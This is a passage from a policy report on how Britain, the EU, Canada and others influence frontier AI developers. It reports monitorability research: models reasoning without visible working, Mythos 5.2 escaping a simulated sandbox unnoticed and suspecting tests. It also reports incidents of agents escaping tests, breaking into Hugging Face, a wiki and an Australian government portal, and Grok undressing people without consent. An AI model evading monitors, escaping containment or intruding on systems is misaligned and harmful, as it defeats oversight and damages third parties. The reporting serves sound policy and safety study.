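How long Britain lost access is not known, because nobody has published the date of the White House request or of its withdrawal. The figure of 17 days, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri and many other accounts give, is the time between the Politico report and the Telegraph report. Anthropic was already withholding Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before the reversal became public, and testing before release would have had to start earlier still. Butcher presents the request as the reason Anthropic withheld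 the model, which would date the request to August at the latest.

### What the institute found in Mythos 5.2

By December there was good evidence that access had returned. On 2 December the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), which draws on its tests of unreleased models, including a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) is the technical report behind it.

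Developers increasingly let AI agents work for hours without human supervision, so they use a second AI system to check the agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues call an agent monitorable to the extent that such a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

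One such property is that a model has to write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem, so the monitor can read it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

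In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about one in six runs overall. The monitor was still useful, because it caught almost all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

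The same table of results includes a model that the institute calls only DERWENT, which escaped unnoticed in 32 per cent of its attempts. The institute did not name the developer. At least one company besides Anthropic was therefore probably giving the institute access to an unannounced model.

In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with a real customer. Apollo Research (2026), which also tests models for developers, argues that outside testers need "white-box" access to deal with this problem. They could then examine and alter the calculations inside a model, for instance to suppress its suspicion and see whether its behaviour changes. The institute would have to ask companies for more access than it gets now, when it has only just regained the access it had before.

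Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, before the findings appeared, and is not known to have changed or delayed the model because of them. Britain learned early about a serious problem, shared what it learned with everyone else, and can hope that developers respond in later models.

### Skill or favour?

One explanation for the reversal is that the institute is too useful to lose. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says that it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American center is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and its staff report to the White House. An administration that wants to know what a new model can do therefore has a practical reason to let the British institute examine it too. Several other institutes, including the American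 one, also use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Before any of this happened, Olson (2026) argued in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI.

The other explanation is that the White House restored, as a favour, access it had withdrawn, and could withdraw it again. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes the institute's access as a system of patronage that depends on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspect, of the US government. The administration had been taking control of such decisions for months. In July, the lists of partners allowed to use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models began to need government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's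 sources disagreed.

The timing favours the second explanation. The institute was as skilled when it lost access in September as when it regained it in October. The reported changes in between were that a minister lobbied and the administration's general attitude softened, with its AI task force saying on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. The institute had also just finished the first phase of improving its own security, which might have reassured officials in Washington. The White House gave no reason for the reversal, so these explanations are inferences.

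The British institute's skill still matters, because it probably helped Narayan's lobbying. France's INESIA and India's institute have little staff of their own, and nobody has reported that the White House worries about what they might see. But skill persuades only officials who want to know what the tests find. An administration that found British results embarrassing, or wanted a concession on trade or online speech, could see a capable foreign institute as a nuisance. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, has already suggested that Britain would get earlier access to American software if it stopped regulating speech online.

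Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute draws the harshest conclusion, that any British AI strategy relying on the AI Security Institute for more than another two years "is unserious". He may be right about early access to the most restricted models, but he seems too pessimistic about the rest of the institute's work. It can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, as it did with Kimi K3, and can buy access to Opus 5.5 like any other customer. Without early access, it would lose the versions without safeguards, the confidential details and the weeks before launch when a company can most easily fix the problems the institute finds. Those led to the changes of 2025, but the institute could still find and report useful jailbreaks after a launch.

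It's hard to see how a national model would have helped. The White House was deciding who could examine American models before their release, and the institute could not have learned what Mythos 5.1 could do by studying a British model as good as Mistral's Large 4. A British model as good as Mythos 5.1 might have helped, but no middle power has one.

### A duty to submit models

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, says that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. Parliament could do that, but the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has rejected the idea. The measures Narayan prepared in October would instead require operators of critical infrastructure to report security breaches involving AI.

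Suppose Parliament had already required developers to give the institute four weeks with a frontier model before releasing it in Britain. The law would have made no difference to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI submitted voluntarily. It would have mattered for Opus 5.5, because Anthropic would have had to reconcile the law with a request from the White House. Anthropic could have let the Americans test the model first, then the British, and launched in Britain a few weeks late. The delay would have annoyed British customers, but the institute would have had access to the model before its British release.

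A law about British releases would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because at its announcement the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Yet its ability to attack British computers did not depend on where its users were. To cover such a model, Parliament would have to regulate models that an American company uses or supplies only in America, which the US government would be unlikely to accept. That government could also turn its request into a legal prohibition, as it did with its export directive in June, and Anthropic would then obey the US, where it has its offices, staff and data centres.

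A legal duty might also produce worse tests. In 2025, OpenAI gave the institute much more than a law would probably have required, including its monitor's reasoning and the ability to turn individual safeguards on and off. A company that complies only because it must could hand over the model and little else. But an institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to be gentle with them. There is no sign that AISI has held back, and its reports on Mythos 5 were blunt, but outsiders cannot see which findings it chose not to publish.

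A duty seems worth having for models on general sale, because it would protect the institute if a company lost interest. It would not have prevented what happened in September, when the American government was the obstacle. Britain could reduce that risk more directly by negotiating a written agreement with Washington on when each country's testers see a new model. An administration could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so openly, rather than through a request that the public learned about from Politico.

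## The European Union: legal duties on foreign developers

The European Union can legally require AI developers to provide what Britain's AI Security Institute can only request. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to require documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, test the model, and remove it from the European market. The Commission has used its power to require documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and has publicly mentioned its power to remove models from the market.

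### The duties above 10^25 operations

The AI Act became law in 2024, after France tried to protect Mistral by keeping binding duties on developers out of it. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

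The stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer that crosses the line must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is not dangerous after all. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer of such a model must:

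- evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, which include attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and tampering.

These duties take up less than a page of the Act, so a code of practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

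A developer that signs the safety chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and promises not to go ahead with a model that exceeds the limit. It must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It must bring in outside evaluators unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It sends the AI Office a report on each new model. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a grave security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

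Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find its own way to show that it meets them. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went far beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers had signed either.

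*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, which took in about $350 billion in 2024, that would be over $10 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before it orders a company to restrict or recall a model, the Commission normally holds a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

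### Four months of enforcement

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until a year later, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). An amending package, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models kept their original date.

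The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than thirty developers on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Cornelißen, most recipients were companies that the Office did not already talk to informally, and the Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

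By then it had several incidents to ask both companies about. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations during tests that summer. In September it emerged that thousands of OpenAI's agents had taken over a small German-language wiki in May and used it as a message board. A week later, security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, that month. The researchers claimed that the agents had looked for flaws to exploit. OpenAI said that it could not confirm this and that its agents had done harmless tasks there.

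OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company did not report the RubyGems incident, and *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (Euractiv) adds that it had not reported the wiki incident either. But *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quotes a spokesman who, when journalists asked about the wiki, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. He may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face.

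The Commission took a harder tone on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. On 9 October it demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. The Commission's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

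In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including the number of incidents and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could begin that month, according to Bloomberg's reporting in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not yet fined a frontier developer or restricted a frontier model under the Act.

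The Act may not cover the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act applies to models that escape while a company is testing them. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both companies' tests. But Article 55 expressly mentions risks that come from development, and the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. An agent inside somebody else's servers has reached real-world conditions, even if its developer never meant to test it there. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has strong powers over finished products but weak ones before release, when this year's accidents happened.

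The AI Office also has few staff for this work. In June, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff but no legal powers. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the Office appoint outside experts to test models, and the Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent scientists. In November, Stuart Russell and other signatories of an open letter to EU leaders complained that the most demanding duties still rest on what companies declare about themselves.

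### What changed, and what California would have required anyway

Since January 2026, American developers have also had to obey California's SB 53. Its main duties apply to companies that exceed its compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its rules overlap substantially with the EU's, so a safety document published this year is poor evidence of European influence.

| | EU (AI Act and code of practice) | California (SB 53) |
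|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office, public summary where needed to reduce risk | Public |
| Report on a new model | Detailed, to the AI Office | Shorter, public |
| Outside evaluators | Normally required | Company states how far it used them |
| Harmful manipulation | Company must assess it | Not covered |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
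| Government access to the model | Commission can demand it | None |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation |

California's SB 53 has stricter publication requirements than the European code. A company can comply with the code without publishing its framework, which may be why METR could find none from Mistral in December 2025, although Mistral had signed the code. SB 53 also expressly covers dangerous models that a company uses only internally, while the EU AI Act's reach is most open to dispute for such models.

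A European effect should be easiest to see in the last five months of 2025, when the EU's duties already applied and California's did not. Two frameworks changed in that period. In August, xAI published its finished framework, about three weeks after it signed the code's safety chapter. It had already promised one under the Seoul commitments, so the code may only have sped up publication. In September, Google added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework tracks. The code, which Google had signed weeks earlier, requires developers to track this danger, and California's SB 53 doesn't. Google attributed the addition to its own research, but it is still the most convincing sign that the code changed an American developer's framework, especially since OpenAI had stopped tracking mass persuasion in April, three months before the code appeared.

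Incident reporting is a second candidate. California mostly requires companies to report incidents that have killed or injured somebody, or in which a catastrophic risk has come true. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face hack was none of these. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones, and the Act's text leaves it unclear how serious an incident has to be. The report also added little to public knowledge, since OpenAI described the hack publicly. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog.

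In mid-September, five days after Regnier's warning, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misbehaving models faster. The Commission's questions were one of several pressures at the time. Days earlier, the leading laboratories had agreed among themselves to do more on safety, and current and former employees were criticising them in public.

Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Washington had cut off all foreigners' access to Mythos 5 three months earlier. But Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the Commission could compel any developer to provide it, so the Act's powers played at most an indirect role.

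American companies have withheld or delayed products in Europe, though apparently not because of these duties. In 2023 Google launched its Bard chatbot there months later than elsewhere, after questions from Ireland's data-protection regulator. In 2024 Meta kept its image-capable Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, shortly after the same regulator had asked it to stop training on Europeans' posts. Both decisions came before the model rules applied. No frontier developer is publicly known to have withheld a model to avoid Article 55.

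### Does the rule travel with the model?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way European rules spread without a treaty. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules. If making one product is cheaper than making two, the company follows those rules everywhere, and other governments may copy them because their own companies already comply. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and asking for consent, and many then had no reason to keep a laxer version for the rest of the world.

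Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI works the same way. Christoph (2026) argues that it mostly does not, because the expensive part, the trained model, can stay identical in every market while the paperwork varies. A developer can give Europeans extensive risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum, at little extra cost. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a company would have to customise its model for each market to escape them elsewhere, which makes the code a worldwide baseline for those who sign it. Their positions overlap, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may mean changing the model, provided the EU states its requirements early enough.

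The duties differ in how much they affect what a company does outside Europe. A company that tests its model for Europe has the results for its other markets too, and securing the servers that hold the weights protects them wherever its customers are. But it can send incident reports and model reports to the EU and nowhere else. Safeguards vary, because refusals trained into a model apply wherever it is used, while a classifier that screens requests is a separate system that a company could run for European customers only. In practice, companies may not limit it to Europe. Anthropic applied the classifier it had trained to satisfy the US government in June to Fable 5 worldwide, so European customers got it too.

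Iradukunda seems right about testing and security, and Christoph about documents. Unfortunately, the Commission has mostly asked for documents. The Act's effect also depends on the developer choosing to sell in Europe, so the Act, like a British testing law, would probably not cover a model such as Mythos 5.1.

### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

In early 2026, before the Commission had its new powers, Leicht argued that safety advocates should stop trying to govern American developers from abroad.

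1. Rules for entering a vital market are in effect rules for development, because it isn't feasible to build a wholly separate AI product for that market. The intention behind laws like the AI Act is therefore to change what happens in California.
2. The European attempt is faltering. The Act is unpopular, its enforcement has slipped repeatedly, and it reflects what people believed about AI in 2023. Leicht spares the code's safety chapter, which he considers effective in itself, but expects that a developer who finds any part too burdensome will call in the US government.
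3. What remains is transparency, and he doubts that the EU adds enough to SB 53 to justify the effort.
4. Laws of this kind work when few people are watching and mid-level officials can settle the details. AI now has the attention of presidents and voters, so resistance comes earlier with each attempt.
5. Trying does harm. American safety advocates have to deny that they are importing European ideas, European governments spend scarce leverage on a global benefit, and advocates lose the credibility they need for more useful work, such as defences against misuse.

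Perhaps surprisingly, he begins by agreeing with Iradukunda about the Brussels effect. He thinks the rules would spread beyond the EU if anyone could enforce them.

Events since then have partly contradicted Leicht. The delays applied to the high-risk rules but not to the model rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's questions. But answering questions takes little more than lawyers' time. Leicht predicted trouble when enforcement became burdensome, and the Commission's enforcement has not reached that point. The White House's interference with British testing in September supports him, because the testing was voluntary and the companies had accepted it. An order to withdraw GPT-6 Astra from Europe would surely provoke more interference.

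He is largely right about transparency, as far as published documents go. But he undervalues the Commission's powers to demand access to a model and to impose a fine large enough to matter to a company, neither of which California has. Still, while those powers go unused, they influence developers only to the extent that developers fear them, and 36 evaluators give developers little reason to.

Public attention has been less one-sided than he expected. People noticed AI this year because agents broke into companies, which made it easier for the Commission to talk of recalls. According to the Financial Times, which Uuk summarises, Brussels also hopes that Washington has become more open to global rules since November's elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress partly because of worries about AI and data centres. But Leicht had already written that a Democratic administration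 would not be keen on Europeans regulating American companies either.

Leicht's claim about harm is the hardest to check. The association with Europe did not stop California from passing a law that resembles part of the European code. There are only impressions, including Leicht's, of whether it stopped other laws or made policymakers in Paris and Berlin less willing to listen to safety advocates. The trade-off he describes is real for a small organisation choosing how to spend its money, but it is less of a problem for the Commission, whose staff have a statute to enforce.

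### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

To test the sceptical view, Schwab and colleagues read the primary legal texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. They recorded each provision relevant to general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had no such provisions. Local experts helped verify the entries, which describe the law as of 30 July 2026.

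Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies, voluntary codes and drafts. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions cover the uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, though South Korea's new law comes close with its duty to assess and reduce risks.

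These findings weaken Leicht's claim that regulation from outside generally fails. The mapping shows that binding regulation of developers has hardly begun outside the EU, and the EU's four months of enforcement are too little evidence to show that the approach fails.

They also weaken the case for the Brussels effect. Two years after the AI Act came into force, none of the other nineteen had copied its central duty. If the Act is spreading, it must be through companies' own behaviour, which a collection of legal texts would not show.

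The mapping also cannot measure influence more generally. Its 22 per cent figure counts a minor notification rule and a power to recall models as one provision each, and its data stop three days before the Commission could enforce anything. Britain has the best-documented record of getting developers to repair their safeguards, although it has no binding rule for frontier models. The EU has by far the strongest law, but the evidence that it has influenced developers consists of a few suggestive dates. The mapping is a good guide to what governments are entitled to demand. Finding out how developers respond would require comparing their tests and safeguards, model by model, before and after each rule took effect.

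### Did European models help?

The EU's influence over foreign AI developers comes from its market of about 450 million people and from the AI Act, which applies to any company selling AI models there. If Mistral had never existed, the Act would impose the same duties on OpenAI, or possibly stricter ones, because France, where Mistral is based, opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023.

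Italy did not need its own frontier model to influence a foreign developer. In March 2023, when the country had no developer to rival OpenAI, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The service returned four weeks later with age checks and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. The case is only a partial guide to regulating dangerous capabilities, because it concerned privacy, where the law was clearer and compliance cheaper.

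Mistral could help in one situation, where the Commission recalls an American model and the US government responds by cutting Europe off from all the others. Europe could then fall back on Mistral's Large 4, and knowing this might make the Commission slightly bolder. Nothing the Commission has said or done since August suggests that it has considered this.

The Commission also has to regulate Mistral. If it raised the systemic-risk threshold just enough to exempt Mistral's Large 4 while it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, the US government could, with some justification, call the Act protectionist.

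## Pressure after public harm: Grok in January 2026 and OpenAI in Canada

The European Commission spent its first four months of enforcement mostly asking for documents. A handful of governments had already got more than that from xAI within twelve days in January 2026. They used older laws, and two of them blocked its chatbot. Canada put similar pressure on OpenAI after a mass shooting in February. Both times, people had already been hurt and the public was angry with a particular company.

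### Twelve days in January

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on X, a social network owned by the same group. Anyone could reply to a photo on X and ask Grok to alter it. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photos, mostly women and sometimes children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. According to Computer Weekly, 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

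X at first blamed its users, warning that it would treat anyone who got Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it. *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* (Cress and McMahon, 2026) reports that X was still referring journalists to that statement on 12 January. Governments had already begun to act by then. The British dates below come from a statement by Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026) confirms that Malaysia's block was in force by 12 January.

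| Date (2026) | Governments | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India gives X 72 hours to act and report back | |
| 5 January | Ofcom gives X until 9 January to explain itself | |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents on Grok | |
| 9 January | | Grok's account on X makes images only for paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
| 11 January | Malaysia orders a block | Indian officials say X has removed about 3,500 items and 600 accounts |
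| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney-general opens an investigation | X stops the account from editing photos of real people into revealing clothes |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block | |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation | |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block, with conditions | |

X introduced its first restriction on the day of Ofcom's deadline, which suggests that Britain influenced the decision. X replied to Ofcom in time, but Ofcom has declined to release the reply, so outsiders cannot tell whether X offered the restriction in it. The restriction was a poor remedy because paying customers could still use Grok to undress people in images, as could anyone using its separate app or website. The British prime minister's office called the restriction insulting to victims.

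The restriction of 14 January is harder to credit to any one country. California had opened its investigation only hours earlier, and American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores. xAI might have acted under American pressure alone. But for most of those twelve days the official pressure came from India, the UK, the EU, Indonesia and Malaysia, and together they probably made xAI act sooner.

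Indonesia and Malaysia have models for their own languages, Sahabat-AI and ILMU, but they could block Grok without relying on these models, because ChatGPT and Gemini were still available.

### How well the fix worked

In mid-January, just after X announced the new restriction, nine Reuters reporters began testing it. They gave the Grok chatbot clothed photos of themselves and their colleagues, asked for sexualised versions and told it that the people in them had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts. When they tried again on 27 and 28 January, it complied in 29 of 43. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in large numbers, so the restriction had worked much better there than in private conversations.

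Malaysia had already lifted its block by the time of the second test. The reporters were in the United States and Britain, so their results don't show how Grok would have responded to users in Malaysia. X had said it would apply one of its new limits, on generating images of real people in underwear and similar clothing, only in countries where such images are illegal. British law allows country-specific limits like this, since Ofcom says the Online Safety Act doesn't require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see.

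xAI could have gone further by retraining the model, since its training data and safety tuning settle whether it can produce sexual images of children at all, as Schwab and colleagues note. X's announcement described only limits on what users could ask for.

Ofcom can fine X up to 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. But in February it said that the Online Safety Act, as written, did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images with the standalone Grok service. In mid-October, nine months after opening its investigation into X, it was still publishing updates. The investigation may yet establish what X should have done before releasing the feature, but the company made its main changes in the first two weeks, when it faced blocks and bad publicity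 and before any regulator had ruled.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's scanning systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

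The AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa (Osman 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*) and met them on 24 February. He said afterwards that he was disappointed to have heard of no substantial new safety measures (Bloomberg Law 2026, *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*). The justice minister said the government would regulate if OpenAI did not change. OpenAI had some reason to doubt that threat, because two earlier attempts to pass an online harms law had failed (Engadget, *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*), but it sent the ministers a list of commitments two days later.

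OpenAI had made the most important change described in the letter months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that it had consulted mental health, behavioural and policing experts "several months ago" and made its criteria for alerting the police more flexible. OpenAI still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but it can now refer a user to the police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

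Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed and got no answer. If O'Leary's account is right, the ministers did not cause the change, and OpenAI might have been able to warn the police before the shooting by reviewing its earlier bans when it loosened the criteria. Solomon asked for such a review in a call with Sam Altman on 4 March and said Altman had agreed. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the call, did not confirm this.

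Some of the promises seem to result from the pressure. OpenAI agreed to set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police "per the request of the Ministers". It also promised to direct distressed users to local services, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use. The point of contact meets the definition of safety influence used here because OpenAI attributes it to the ministers, but it is a small change.

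The looser criteria apply beyond Canada. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes them in nearly the same words as the letter and presents them as general policy. Canada therefore probably had little influence on them, and the change it clearly did obtain applies only to Canada. Canadian ministers may still deserve some credit for getting the criteria published, since other governments can now hold the company to them.

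### Too few reports or too many?

A lower threshold for reporting users to police also has drawbacks. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) that companies should instead be more open about their rules. He told BetaKit that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees little difference with a chatbot. The media commentator Amber Mac disagrees because a chatbot, unlike an email service, replies to the user and is designed to be agreeable and persuasive.

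Geist's worry is partly about scale, since ChatGPT had roughly 900 million weekly users at the time of the shooting. If OpenAI wrongly reported one user in a million each week, police forces would receive 900 false alarms a week, many of them about novelists or frightened teenagers. Mac's point is a good reason to watch how the chatbot responds, but it doesn't reduce the number of false alarms. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the new threshold is better without knowing how many people the company reports and how many of them turn out to be dangerous. O'Leary promised in the letter to keep working on transparency about referrals, but did not promise to publish these figures.

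OpenAI has been much less forthcoming about what happened in this case. It refused British Columbia's request for the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT (Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026)). In September the province sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company's leaders overruled reviewers who had recommended telling the police. No court has yet tested that allegation. OpenAI had asked the California court to dismiss similar claims by victims and their families, partly by arguing that courts could more easily compel evidence in British Columbia. Six weeks later it was challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

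Canada's privacy regulators got more precise commitments from OpenAI than Canadian ministers did. In May the regulators concluded a three-year investigation of how OpenAI had developed ChatGPT and found that the company had not respected Canadian privacy law. paNOW (2026) reports that the company agreed, among other things, to test within six months whether its models refuse to reveal the names and birth dates of public figures' children, and to send quarterly reports until it had met every commitment. Public anger had got the ministers an answer in two days, but without deadlines. The regulators had a statute and a list of specific faults to work from.

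### Cohere and the Canadian safety institute

Canada has a national developer, Cohere, and the federal government has promised it up to C$240 million towards computing power. There is no sign that having Cohere helped Canada put pressure on OpenAI. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention Cohere, and the ministers threatened to regulate OpenAI rather than replace it. Cohere sells mainly to businesses and governments, so Canadians who gave up ChatGPT would most likely have moved to another American chatbot. Cohere's engineers could have advised the ministers on what to ask for, but nobody has reported that they did.

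After the March call, Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's new systems for identifying dangerous users. The institute funds research, tests models jointly with other countries' institutes and advises developers. It opened in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years, much less than its British counterpart. On 10 April, Solomon said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*).

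That access counts as information, and the institute got it through ministers' pressure on OpenAI rather than its own technical reputation. The access could still matter a great deal, because politicians can demand a better threshold but are poorly equipped to judge whether a company has chosen one. No report had become public by early December.

### An intrusion in Australia

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, while researching spending on medicines in an internal exercise. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that OpenAI took three months to disclose the breach. The agent opened non-public files, but the government found no evidence that it had accessed personal information (Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed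 govt portal*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed "extreme concern" to Altman and ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026).

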